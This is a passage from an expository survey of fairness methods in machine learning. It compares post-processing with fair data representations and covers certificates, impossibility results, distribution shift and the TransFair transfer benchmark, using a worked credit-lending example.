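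Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a method must include fairness in the learning process to work in general. They propose splitting the data, training with an approximate fairness constraint on one half and correcting the remaining unfairness on the other. But they also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general. For practical use, they suggest a weaker condition, based on averages and correlations, that makes training tractable for linear models. So even if the best fair rule is among those being searched, a training algorithm may not find it.

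Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared thousands of models and saw no sign of these counterexamples in their datasets. They suggest that modern methods such as boosted decision trees already produce scores close to the ideal on tabular data, but they did not test images or text.

### Post-processing's own claim to flexibility

Post-processing, like pre-processing, can work with any learning algorithm. Cruz and Hardt point out that a single post-processing program can handle any model that produces scores, and any fairness standard that depends only on true outcomes, predictions and groups. The bank can replace a simple formula with a neural network and run the same program again. The reductions method also accepts many kinds of model, but it must train the chosen model repeatedly. With boosted decision trees, Cruz and Hardt found that this took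 about ten times as long as ordinary training.

Post-processing is also possible when the bank has no control over training. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the examples of a vendor that retrains its model on its own schedule and an online service that returns predictions without revealing how it makes them. A customer of either can't repair the training data or add a constraint, but can set thresholds on the output. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) makes a similar case for clinics that use risk scores when treating opioid addiction with medication. Clinics with few resources could make their decisions fairer without retraining a model or changing established workflows.

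Post-processing also makes it easy to change the fairness standard. A bank that has repaired its data for demographic parity and then learns that its regulator wants equal opportunity must start again. With post-processing, it would only have to calculate new thresholds. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) includes a procedure for changing the permitted gap in demographic parity. The procedure first checks whether the trained model already meets the new limit. If not, it finds new group thresholds by binary search, halving the range of possible values at each step. This takes far less computing than retraining.

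Thresholds that differ by group require the bank to know each applicant's group, which may be unavailable or unlawful to use. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid this by training a small additional model T and adding its output to the original score:

fair score(x) = original score(x) + T(x).

T takes the applicant's features as input, but not the group. Training favors new scores close to the old ones and adds a penalty for unfairness, which can come from almost any in-processing method that uses one. For generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this objective differs only by a constant from that of the corresponding in-processing method, so both have the same solution. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in their experiments on several standard datasets the two approaches gave similar trade-offs.

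Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, use a weighted average instead:

fair score(x) = α(x) × original score(x) + (1 − α(x)) × simple model's score(x).

The method learns the simple model and the weight α(x), which can vary between applicants, and leaves the original model unchanged. The new score lies between the two models' scores, so a probability remains a valid probability. The same formula works for predicting amounts, such as salaries, and for survival analysis, which predicts how long until an event occurs. In tests on eight real datasets, the method could reduce the gaps between groups in all three kinds of prediction.

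Like thresholds, these add-ons work whatever algorithm produced the original model, but they also need access to the applicant's features. To train them, the bank must know the groups of at least some past applicants.

### One correction per model

People who favour repairing the data first can accept most of this, but they reply that a constraint or a set of thresholds covers only one model, so someone must repeat the work for every new one. Suppose the bank retrains its two-level model and the true positive rate in group B improves from 60% to 70%, while nothing else changes. If the bank keeps the old approval probabilities, which had equalised the two groups' rates, group A stays at 60% and is now 10 points behind group B.

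For a new task, the savings department can reuse the bank's post-processing software but not its thresholds, which depend on who repaid. To set new thresholds for equal opportunity or equalized odds, it needs data on people whose group and savings behaviour it already knows, with enough people in each group to estimate error rates. Woodworth and colleagues give a sample size sufficient to distinguish a model with equalized odds from one with a gap of at least 10 points. The size is about 69,000 records at 95% confidence if the smallest combination of group and outcome makes up 15% of the data. A smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the department would learn little from 200 records.

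Correcting each model also depends on every team doing it competently. Sohn and colleagues defend pre-processing despite its weaker trade-offs because it spares developers this work and applies the same standard to all their models. Ţifrea and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, in a system with several components, correcting each one separately may not make the whole system fair. For example, one model might select applicants for review and another might decide on their loans.

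The reply is weaker when corrections are cheap. In the earlier cost comparison, correcting and auditing each model cost $10,000, while training on repaired data reduced each model's value by $4,000, so a single repair paid off for a company with 36 models. If post-processing software and automatic audits cut the $10,000 to $3,000, the repair would reduce each model's value by more than correcting it would cost, and would not pay off for any number of models.

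That calculation assumes that the company can require its teams to correct their models. A credit bureau that sells records to other firms can't set thresholds in a buyer's lending system or add a constraint to the buyer's training. Even a willing buyer could apply a correction only if the bureau also supplied group membership, at least for training. If such a producer doesn't repair its data before selling it, there will often be no protection.

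## What repaired data can guarantee for unknown tasks

A credit bureau that sells repaired records will never see most of the models its buyers train, so it needs a limit on unfairness that follows from the repaired data alone. Such a limit exists for demographic parity and has a short proof.

### A cap on every model

Suppose the repaired record Z puts each applicant in one of three categories. Group A has 50%, 30% and 20% of its members in categories 1, 2 and 3, and group B has 40%, 30% and 30%. A bank that sees nothing but Z can only choose which categories to approve. It has eight choices, including approving nobody and approving everybody, and none produces a gap in approval rates above 10 points. For example, approving only category 1 gives rates of 50% and 40%, while approving categories 1 and 3 gives 70% in both groups.

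In general, let p_A(z) and p_B(z) be the shares of each group in category z. If the bank approves a set of categories C, then

gap = | Σ_{z in C} (p_A(z) − p_B(z)) |.

To make this as large as possible, the bank would approve exactly those categories in which group A has the larger share. Each group's shares add up to 1, so over all categories the positive and negative differences cancel out. The positive ones therefore add up to half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance (TV) between the groups:

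gap ≤ TV = ½ Σ_z | p_A(z) − p_B(z) |.

In the example, this distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. Deciding at random within a category only averages the eight choices, so it cannot produce a larger gap. Madras and colleagues define the same distance as the largest difference between the groups that any yes-or-no test can detect. A classifier is a yes-or-no test, so the cap also holds when Z is a list of numbers from a neural network. The argument uses no task label, so the cap covers repayment, savings accounts and tasks not yet known.

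McNamara and colleagues prove that the cap is tight, and that the model that best guesses people's group reaches it. Guessing "A" for category 1 and "B" for the others is right for 50% of group A and 60% of group B. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 55%. The cap is always twice the best guesser's balanced accuracy minus 1.

Even when the difference between two groups' approval rates is capped at a small value, their ratio can be far from one. A bank that approves only category 3 approves 20% of group A and 30% of group B, so group A's rate is two thirds of group B's, below the four fifths that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a rule of thumb. McNamara and colleagues give a separate bound for the ratio, which depends on the category where one group is most concentrated. If the groups are equally large and one of them makes up a share η of that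 category, the worst ratio is (1 − η)/η. A rare category can make the worst ratio very low while adding almost nothing to the total variation distance.

### From a sample to a certificate

The bureau can only estimate the groups' shares from a sample. This is a minor problem with three categories and thousands of people. But a neural encoder may give every person a different list of numbers, and the shares can't be estimated by counting when each list belongs to only one person. Gitiaux and Rangwala show that if an encoder never gives two different records the same representation, there is some population in which Z reveals everyone's group, yet no auditor can detect this from a finite sample.

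Their remedy, adding random noise to Z, limits how far the best auditor falls short of the true cap. On average the shortfall is at most

2 × exp(m² / 2σ²) × (1/√n_A + 1/√n_B),

where m is the greatest length of any representation before the noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in the sample. With 10,000 people per group, this is about 7 points if m equals σ and 30 points if m is twice σ. If m is three times σ, the bound exceeds 100 points and is worthless. The proof therefore requires noise nearly as strong as the signal, although Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence in their experiments that the noise worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

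Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, restrict the encoder instead. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells by a series of questions about their features. Everyone in a cell receives the same record. The tree picks questions that separate the labels of one task while keeping the groups mixed. Jovanović and colleagues then calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the parity gap of any model trained on the cells:

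1. They estimate each group's share of the population and work out how far the estimate could be off.
2. In each cell, they count the members of each group among people whose records played no part in building the tree. From the counts they calculate an upper limit on how well anyone could guess the group there.
3. They average these limits over a further set of people and add an allowance for sampling error. The result, S, is an upper limit on the best guesser's balanced accuracy.
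4. The certificate is 2S − 1.

The steps together have at most a 5% chance of producing a limit that is too low. If the allowances for sampling error added 2 points to the 55% in the three-category example, the certificate would be 14 points, compared with a true cap of 10.

On a set of US health records with age as the protected attribute, one FARE representation had a certificate of 39.1 points, and a small neural network trained on it had a gap of 26.2 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other models on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below the certificate.

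The certificate gets weaker as the representation becomes more informative. On census data from California, a tree with at most three cells and a strong emphasis on fairness had a certificate of 2.8 points, and a model trained on it predicted incomes with 73.5% accuracy. With up to 50 cells and less emphasis on fairness, accuracy rose to 81.2% and the certificate to 30.3 points. When Jovanović and colleagues chose representations of the health records for five new tasks, some certificates reached 73 points, a limit too high to be of much use to a regulator.

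Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the producer choose the cap ε in advance, along with a permitted chance δ of exceeding it. Their method, FRG, keeps the neural encoder and works as follows:

1. It sets aside part of the data for a final test.
2. On the rest, it trains an encoder that it expects to pass, and then an adversary that predicts people's group from Z.
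3. On the data set aside, it measures the gap in the adversary's answers and calculates a confidence interval for it.
4. If the whole interval lies within the cap, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

FRG does not try a second encoder on the same test data, since an unfair one would eventually pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues prove that the released encoder stays within the cap with probability at least 1 − δ, under three assumptions. All the people must be drawn independently from one population, the sample must be large enough for the t-test behind the confidence interval, and the adversary must be the best possible one. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a buyer with a better network than the adversary could exceed the cap. FARE doesn't need this assumption because the best guess within a cell can be calculated from the counts. Luo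 and colleagues also tried a version of FRG without an adversary, based on the mutual information between Z and the group, but its limits were too loose to be useful in practice.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on the Adult data, the health records and Californian incomes, with sex as the protected attribute in the first two and marital status in the third. They permitted a 10% chance of failure and trained each method 20 times per setting. FRG kept the gap within the cap in at least 90% of runs, even when the task was to predict the protected attribute itself, and it usually found a solution. Most of the older methods, including Madras and colleagues' LAFTR, exceeded the cap more often. FARE also stayed within the cap, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger.

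Twenty runs give only a rough check on a failure rate, because a method that failed 20% of the time would still have two or fewer failures in 20 runs about one time in five. A strict cap can also remove most of the data's predictive value. When Luo and colleagues required a gap of at most 3.5 points on the Adult data with 99% confidence, the best AUC was 0.59, and at the most cautious settings it was 0.50, no better than guessing.

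Both methods can also certify equalized odds by repeating the procedure for each true outcome, using only the people with that outcome. This requires the task's labels, so for unknown tasks the certificates cover only demographic parity.

### When different people apply

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) disputes the claim by Zemel and colleagues that a repaired representation can make any learning algorithm fair. It distinguishes three kinds of user, two of which match Madras's malicious and indifferent vendors. If the user is malicious, every possible classifier on Z must be fair. If the user is accuracy-driven, only the most accurate classifiers on Z need to be fair. If the user is fairness-driven, Z only has to permit some classifier that is both fair and reasonably accurate.

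If a producer adds a column to the repaired data, the effect depends on the user's goal. The extra column can only increase what a malicious user can do, and it can only widen the choices of a fairness-driven user. For an accuracy-driven user, it can make the result fairer or less fair, depending on the other columns.

The total variation cap holds even for malicious users, but only in the population where the producer measured it. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation guarantees demographic parity in every population. Any rule that approves some people and refuses others must treat someone in group A differently from someone in group B. If everyone in A gets the same answer, someone in B gets the other answer. If people in A get different answers, then anyone in B is treated differently from someone in A. In a population where half the people are like that person in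 A and half are like that person in B, the rule approves one whole group and refuses the other. Only a rule that gives everyone the same answer avoids this, and a representation that permits only such rules is useless.

Much milder changes can also break the guarantee. Suppose that when the bureau repairs its data, Z is 1 for half of each group and 0 for the rest, so the cap is zero. Later the bank advertises in new places, and Z is 1 for 70% of the applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B. Accepting everyone with Z = 1 now produces a 30-point gap, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

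Lechner and colleagues point out that applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years, but one of their illustrations is misleading. They describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a branch with 80 and 37 applicants. Demographic parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' relative size does not by itself affect it. If half the 80 and about half the 37 have Z = 1, the approval rates still match. The guarantee fails when the mix of people within a group changes.

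The size of that change limits the damage. By the triangle inequality for total variation distance,

new gap ≤ old cap + shift in group A + shift in group B,

where each shift is the distance between a group's old and new distributions of Z. In the example, the shifts are 0.20 and 0.10, and the old cap was zero, so the 30-point gap is the worst that shifts of this size can cause. A producer who knows only how much the original features have changed can use that figure instead, because encoding the data never increases the distance. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) states this rule and relies on it in its proofs.

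*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies one common kind of change, in which a group's base rate moves but the distribution of features among members with the same outcome does not. Suppose a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. If a recession reduces the share of reliable payers in group B from 30% to 20%, the group's approval rate falls from 38% to 32%, while both error rates stay the same. Equalized odds therefore still holds after the recession, but demographic parity no longer does. This is a problem for pre-processing, because demographic parity is the standard it can certify for unknown tasks. The paper proposes a form of post-processing that estimates the new base rates from unlabelled applicants and then chooses new thresholds.

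There is little evidence on how much real shifts matter. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015, tested it on 2016 data and saw some deterioration. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the features or groups to future work, though they note that a change in how labels relate to the features cannot affect their guarantee. A shift might even be a reason to repair data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) argues that fair representations cannot improve predictive performance in an unchanged population but may do so after a shift, depending on what caused the bias in the training data. If group membership predicted the label only because of how the records were collected, a model without access to group information may predict better once that pattern disappears. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about performance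 rather than fairness.

### Equal approval rates, unequal mistakes

Even in a population that never changes, capping the parity gap at zero allows the largest possible difference in error rates. Suppose Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups. In group A, everyone with Z = 1 repays and everyone with Z = 0 defaults. In group B, everyone with Z = 1 defaults and everyone with Z = 0 repays. A bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves half of each group, but those approved are exactly the people who would repay in group A and exactly the people who would default in group B. Knowing Z alone doesn't help identify a person's group, but knowing both Z and the outcome does.

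Could a producer rule this out by designing Z for a few tasks that it knows about? Lechner and colleagues prove that this is generally impossible with even two tasks. Take a single unchanging population and two different tasks, with unequal base rates in at least one of them. Then no representation can have all of these properties:

- Every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds for the first task.
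- Every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds for the second task.
- It is possible to predict both labels perfectly from Z.

(The theorem as stated overlooks one trivial exception. If the second label is simply the opposite of the first, such as default and repayment, Z can consist of the label itself and have all three properties.)

The proof considers using a perfect prediction for one task to make decisions in the other. Each prediction must then satisfy equalized odds with respect to the other task's label. Together, these conditions imply that the four combinations of the two labels occur in the same proportions in both groups, so the base rates must be equal.

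In the savings department's data, 40 people in each group opened an account. Of these, 10 in group A and 5 in group B had repaid their loans. If the department offered accounts to everyone with a perfect repayment record, it would reach 25% of the people who opened an account in group A and 12.5% in group B. It would also reach 83% of those who did not open one in group A and 42% in group B.

But a department that wanted savers would not choose its customers this way. The theorem assumes that Z permits perfect predictions of who will open an account. Perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds because both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so an accuracy-driven user who found them would treat both groups equally. The two-task theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers malicious or careless users, but it leaves open whether one is possible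 for users who only want accurate predictions.

### Tasks that the data predict well

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) take up that question in *Fair Representation*. They describe their work as complementing Lechner and colleagues' results by showing what is possible without a shift. Their guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, α, is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, so a small α means that Z reveals little about group membership. The second, β, is 1 minus the distance between the distributions of Z for people with positive and negative labels, so a small β means that Z predicts the label well. For example, if the best balanced accuracy achievable from Z is 90%, β is 0.2.

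Shen and colleagues consider seven measures of unfairness: the demographic parity gap, the gaps in true and false positive rates, the average of those two, and three measures of calibration. They prove that for any model trained on Z,

unfairness ≤ C × max(α, β),

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. To find the exact limit, they search for the worst population consistent with all these figures. This sounds hopeless, but they show that for the error rates it is enough to consider representations with eight possible values, which turns the search into a linear program with 32 unknown probabilities.

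They computed these limits for representations that they had trained without task labels. One came from the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. Another came from pictures of objects on a robot arm, with the object's colour in that role and no connection between colour and the other attributes. Each pair of figures gives the measured gap, followed by the guaranteed limit, in percentage points:

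| | Adult, predicting income | Robot pictures, predicting background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy in predicting the protected attribute | 57.3% | 50.7% |
| Balanced accuracy in predicting the task label | 68.1% | 96.1% |
| Demographic parity gap | 2.9 / 14.6 | 0.2 / 1.4 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 3.8 / 100 | 0.4 / 10.6 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.0 / 52.6 | 0.3 / 10.6 |

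The robot pictures are a favorable case for the theory. On the Adult data, the limit on the gap in true positive rates is 100 points, which rules out nothing, even though the measured gap is small. Jovanović and colleagues add that these limits are not strict certificates. Shen and colleagues estimate how well anyone could predict the protected attribute by training a neural network, and they don't allow for a better predictor or for sampling error.

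Shen and colleagues argue that models for tasks Z predicts badly would be inaccurate, so people are unlikely to deploy them. The coin example supports this when the two groups are equally large. Approving everyone with Z = 1 is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B, so the model is right half the time and no bank would use it. But if group B makes up only 5% of applicants, the same rule is right 95% of the time, and many banks would gladly use it even though it gets every decision about group B wrong.

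In this version of the example, α is 0, β is 0.1 and the gap in true positive rates is 100 points, so C must be at least 10. The smaller a group is, the better Z must predict the label for the guarantee to protect that group. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a small minority is protected, and the producer would need labelled data from the minority to know whether Z relates to the label in the same way there.

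### Why unequal base rates get in the way

The guarantee is perfect when α and β are both zero, but the bank can never reach that point. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that for a yes-or-no label, the total variation distance between the groups' labels is the difference in their base rates, which is 0.30 for repayment. If Z allowed a perfect prediction of repayment, that prediction would be a classifier on Z with a parity gap of 0.30. No classifier on Z can have a parity gap larger than the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, so α would have to be at least 0.30. Z can be independent of the group and predict repayment perfectly only if both groups repay at the same rate.

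The same reasoning shows what the bank must give up. Within each group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate by no more than the error rate. With a cap of α on the difference between approval rates, this gives

error in group A + error in group B ≥ 0.30 − α,

a bound that *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves in general form. If α is 0.10, the two error rates add up to at least 20 points, so with groups of equal size at least one decision in ten is wrong.

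If the bureau insists on α = 0, it can do no better than the following representation of the bank's 200 past applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 30 people, all repaid | 30 people, all repaid |
| Category 2 | 30 people, all repaid | 30 people, none repaid |
| Category 3 | 40 people, none repaid | 40 people, none repaid |

The bank has to decide what to do with category 2. If it refuses everyone there, it approves only half of the people in group A who would repay, but all of those in group B. If it approves everyone there, its false positive rate is zero in group A and 43% in group B. Each policy produces 30 mistakes, all in one group. This happens even though the bank is not malicious and has the best data that exact independence permits.

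For ordinary lenders, this arithmetic is a more serious limit than the two-task theorem. The theorem applies only if someone misuses a prediction, but unequal base rates cause unequal errors even when a bank uses the data exactly as the bureau intended. The bureau can reduce the problem by accepting a larger α, but this also permits a larger parity gap in every other task.

### Ordinary users and ordinary shifts

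Lechner and colleagues' proof about populations is correct, but it constructs an extreme population, unlike any bank's applicants, that contains only people whom the rule treats in opposite ways. The proof establishes that a producer cannot promise demographic parity to every user unconditionally. A bureau whose buyers all lend to similar people in the same region could still offer a cap of, say, 10 points plus an allowance for moderate shifts. Someone who publishes a dataset for worldwide use has no basis for choosing that allowance.

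The bureau is also well placed to notice a shift, because it converts every new applicant's record and can see how the distribution of Z changes at each bank. If it knows the group of enough applicants, it can recalculate the cap without outcomes or access to the bank's model. This makes the guarantee more practical, but it adds work that a single repair was meant to avoid. A company whose 12 teams serve 12 different sets of customers would need 12 recurring checks instead of the one audit proposed in the original argument.

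Ordinary misuse could do more damage than an unusual population. Shen and colleagues imagine buyers who match repaired records to their own loan histories by name, email address or social security number. Such a buyer can also attach a first name or an old address to Z, which voids the cap just as keeping the original records would. The bureau could do the matching itself and return only Z with the buyer's labels attached, but it would then have to see those labels.

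## How repaired data perform on tasks nobody planned for

A certificate limits how unfair a savings model trained on repaired data can be, but the savings department also needs the data to be useful for predicting who will open an account, which only experiments can show. In these experiments, the producer repairs the data using the labels of one task, called the proxy task. Other people then use the repaired data for a transfer task, whose labels the producer did not have. Pouget and colleagues point out that most papers on fair representations omit the transfer task or treat it briefly, and compare methods on the proxy task.

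### A test that a single bit would pass

Suppose the credit bureau uses repayment as its proxy task, and a model g trained on the repaired records Z predicts repayment correctly for 75% of applicants, with a parity gap of 5 points. The bureau could replace each repaired record with a single bit, g(Z), which is 1 if the model would approve the applicant and 0 otherwise. A bank that follows the bit gets the same accuracy and parity gap, so a test on repayment cannot distinguish the bit from the full record.

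If anything, the bit would look better. A bank can only approve everyone, refuse everyone, follow the bit or do the opposite. The first two options produce no gap and the other two a gap of 5 points, so the bureau can easily estimate the worst case. Pouget and colleagues conclude that judging representations on the proxy task alone reduces the problem to in-processing, because the ideal representation is then just the output of a fair model. From the bit, the savings department would learn only whether each person is likely to repay a loan.

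Many prominent methods create the same incentive by giving the reconstruction term a weight of zero, so keeping information lowers the encoder's training loss only when it helps predict the proxy label.

A repair can destroy even the information in the binary label. Oldfield and colleagues applied Zemel and colleagues' method to 1,000 German credit records, of which 700 had a positive label before the repair and all 1,000 had one after it. The gap in positive labels between groups fell from 7.5 percentage points to zero, a perfect fairness score, but there was nothing left to predict. Their 2025 benchmark does not measure the effect on other tasks, since it too uses one label per dataset.

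### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues built the TransFair benchmark from two datasets, each with one proxy task and four transfer tasks. The first has 183,896 census records of working people in California, with sex as the protected attribute. The second has 218,415 records of hospital patients, with age above or below 60 as the protected attribute. For the hospital data, the proxy task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, a score for serious illnesses, is above zero, and the transfer tasks are to predict conditions that the dataset identifies only by codes.

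A transfer task qualified only if a model trained on unrepaired data had a parity gap between 5 and 50 points. With a smaller gap there is little to repair, and with a larger one fairness may be impossible at any useful accuracy. The tasks were also meant to be moderately difficult and to vary in their similarity to the proxy. Similarity was measured by the simple matching coefficient, the share of people who have the same label on both tasks.

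| Task | Labels that match the proxy's | Parity gap without repair (points) | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census:** income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 6.5 | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| Earnings above $70,000 | 86.3% | 6.6 | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 5.5 | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 59.3% | 6.6 | 72.7% | 59.5% |
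| Worked at least 50 weeks in the year | 54.5% | 5.4 | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| **Hospital:** Charlson index above zero (proxy) | 100% | 35.8 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| METAB3 | 70.3% | 39.4 | 78.4% | 65.1% |
| NEUMENT | 63.3% | 24.2 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| ARTHSPIN | 61.9% | 17.4 | 79.4% | 67.9% |
| MSC2a3 | 50.0% | 20.1 | 78.4% | 61.9% |

Pouget and colleagues read a coefficient of 50% as independence, which is correct only if at least one of the labels is evenly split. If 30% of people have one condition and 30% have another, unrelated labels match for 58% of people (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how closely two tasks are related.

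The benchmark compares five methods, all of which used only the proxy label to judge what information was worth keeping. One is FARE, the decision tree of Jovanović and colleagues. The other four train neural networks:

- **FNF** uses reversible networks to make the two groups' representations overlap.
- **CVIB** and **FCRL** limit how much information about the group the representation contains.
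- **sIPM-LFR** reduces a statistical distance between the groups' representations.

Pouget and colleagues ran each method with many settings to get different balances of accuracy and fairness. For every task, they trained a small neural network five times on each representation and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap.

All five methods did reasonably well on transfer tasks closely related to the proxy, such as earnings above $70,000 and METAB3, but much worse on weakly related ones, such as weeks worked and MSC2a3. FARE seemed best on the proxy tasks, but sIPM-LFR was as good or slightly better on some others, including commuting time. A producer who chose a method by its proxy score could therefore choose the wrong one for the teams that use the data.

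On the hospital data, some representations meant to be fair led to larger parity gaps than the unrepaired records did. Pouget and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the best predictor of opening a savings account is having children, which is equally common in both groups. A savings model trained on the original records relies on this predictor and has a parity gap of zero. Having children does not predict repayment, so a bureau that repairs the data for lending discards it. The bureau keeps a blurred version of income that is "high" for 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The lending gap falls from 32 points to 10, but the savings model must now use the blurred income, and its gap rises from zero to 10.

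To test whether the difficult tasks were simply hard to predict fairly, Pouget and colleagues retrained FARE directly on the label of each transfer task. They got a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on all of them. The advantage over the version trained on the proxy label was generally larger for less related tasks. The repair had therefore removed necessary information that was present in the original records.

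Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two datasets, one fairness measure (demographic parity) and one simple type of model for the later tasks. The census dataset is also a mild test of fairness, because the gaps without repair are only 5 to 7 points.

### Rewarding a repair for keeping information

If the proxy label causes the problem, a producer could ignore the label and reward the encoder for preserving the original record. Pouget and colleagues tried this with three of the methods. For sIPM-LFR and CVIB, they turned the proxy term off and the reconstruction term on. FARE had no reconstruction term, so they added one.

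The original FARE builds its tree by choosing questions that make this quantity small:

(1 − γ) × Gini(label) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(group)).

Gini impurity is 0 when everyone in a cell is alike and 0.5 when two kinds of people are evenly mixed. The weight γ sets the balance between separating the labels and mixing the groups. The new version replaces the label term with the average squared distance between each person's record and the mean record of the cell. Each cell then holds people who are similar overall, whether or not they have the same income or illness.

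Using the reconstruction term instead of the proxy term greatly improved FARE on the weakly related tasks but made it worse on the closely related ones. A tree can keep only a limited amount of detail, so detail about the whole record replaces detail about the proxy. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but remained poor on MSC2a3. Pouget and colleagues suggest combining the two terms, though these experiments used only one at a time.

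The improved version of FARE could use up to 12,800 cells, whereas the original used at most 200. Above 200 cells, FARE's certificate generally cannot be calculated, so a producer may have to choose between data that suit many tasks and a proven limit on unfairness. The extra cells also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reconstruction term, since dividing people more finely preserves more information by itself.

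### Newer methods and other tests

Later studies used different sets of tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with TransFair's. The closest is the test of FRG by Luo and colleagues, who also used the hospital data but with sex as the protected attribute. They tuned every method's settings on the illness task and then used the representations to predict patients' ages, a label that had not been used to train any of the methods.

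Three older methods, including LAFTR, exceeded the permitted parity gap more often on age than on illness. Two of them did not use the illness labels in training. Luo and colleagues suspect that the fairness constraint overfitted to the illness task, which could happen through the choice of settings alone. Turning off the proxy term may therefore not be enough if the producer still uses the proxy task to choose between versions of the repair.

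FRG stayed within its limit on age, and most of the methods trained on illness labels, including FARE and LAFTR, had the lowest AUC. Giving FRG the illness labels did not significantly improve its predictions, even of illness, so on these data it lost little by repairing the data without a particular task in mind. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one transfer task on one dataset. The study's other tasks were either used for tuning or involved predicting the protected attribute.

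In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six datasets to see whether fair decisions on the proxy task meant that the representation no longer revealed group membership. They tried to predict the protected attribute from each representation using automated machine learning, software that searches for the best model and settings. For methods that add randomness or round the representation to a few values, the predictions got closer to random guessing as the weight on fairness increased. For the other four methods, including Zemel and colleagues', the predictions often remained much better than guessing.

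One adversarial method made fair decisions on the COMPAS data, but its representation still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues give an explanation that applies to any test on a single task. When the label and the group are correlated, a model that predicts the label badly will also show a fairly small gap between groups, so a small gap may reflect a weak model. A later user with a stronger model or a different label can still exploit the group information left in the representation. They therefore consider such representations unsafe to give to other users, although they did not measure how unfair models for other labels would be.

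The broadest recent test, on 120 census tasks not used in training, evaluated a pretrained model rather than repaired data. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) improved fairness by 32–75% compared with the strongest similar model, but accuracy fell by 2–11%. Their model receives labelled examples and group membership for every new task, information that a producer of repaired data doesn't have for unforeseen tasks.

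### How later preparation can change a repair

Analysts usually prepare their data before training a model. They fill in missing values (imputation), put columns on a common scale (scaling), convert categories into numbers (encoding) and drop columns that seem unhelpful (feature selection). Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, measured how 69 such steps affected fairness in 37 sequences of preparation and training, most of them from the data science site Kaggle.

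They removed one step at a time, or replaced it if the model could not run without it, and compared the decisions. For each group, they calculated

net change = (people the step moves to approval − people it moves to refusal) / size of the group,

and took the difference between the groups. In one model of German credit risk, two ordinary steps turned an 11.7-point gap in favour of men into a 0.5-point gap in favour of women. The analyst had not chosen either step as a fairness correction.

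Scaling was mostly harmless, but selecting a subset of features often increased unfairness. Adding or removing rows to balance the labels had the largest effects. Deleting rows with missing values also introduced bias, which Biswas and Rajan attribute to missing values being more common in minority groups. In the Titanic passenger data, this removed a fifth of the rows. Filling in the missing values (imputation) was fairer there, but *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which imputation gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deletion. It also cites a study in which the effect of imputation depended on the type of model.

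Overall accuracy does not reliably reveal accuracy gaps between groups. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) reports that medical researchers found that imputation methods with nearly the same overall performance can produce different gaps. The survey found no tools that help analysts trace such effects.

Biswas and Rajan started from unrepaired data, so their results show that routine steps can change a gap but not that they undo a repair. Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*. They added duplicate and malicious records to two datasets, then applied reweighing and removed the bad records in different orders. The table gives the ratio of positive prediction rates between groups, where 1 means parity.

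| | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| No repair or cleaning | 0.048 | 0.650 |
| Reweighing only | 0.400 | 1.005 |
| Reweighing, then cleaning | 0.375 | 0.831 |
| Cleaning, then reweighing | 0.684 | 0.874 |

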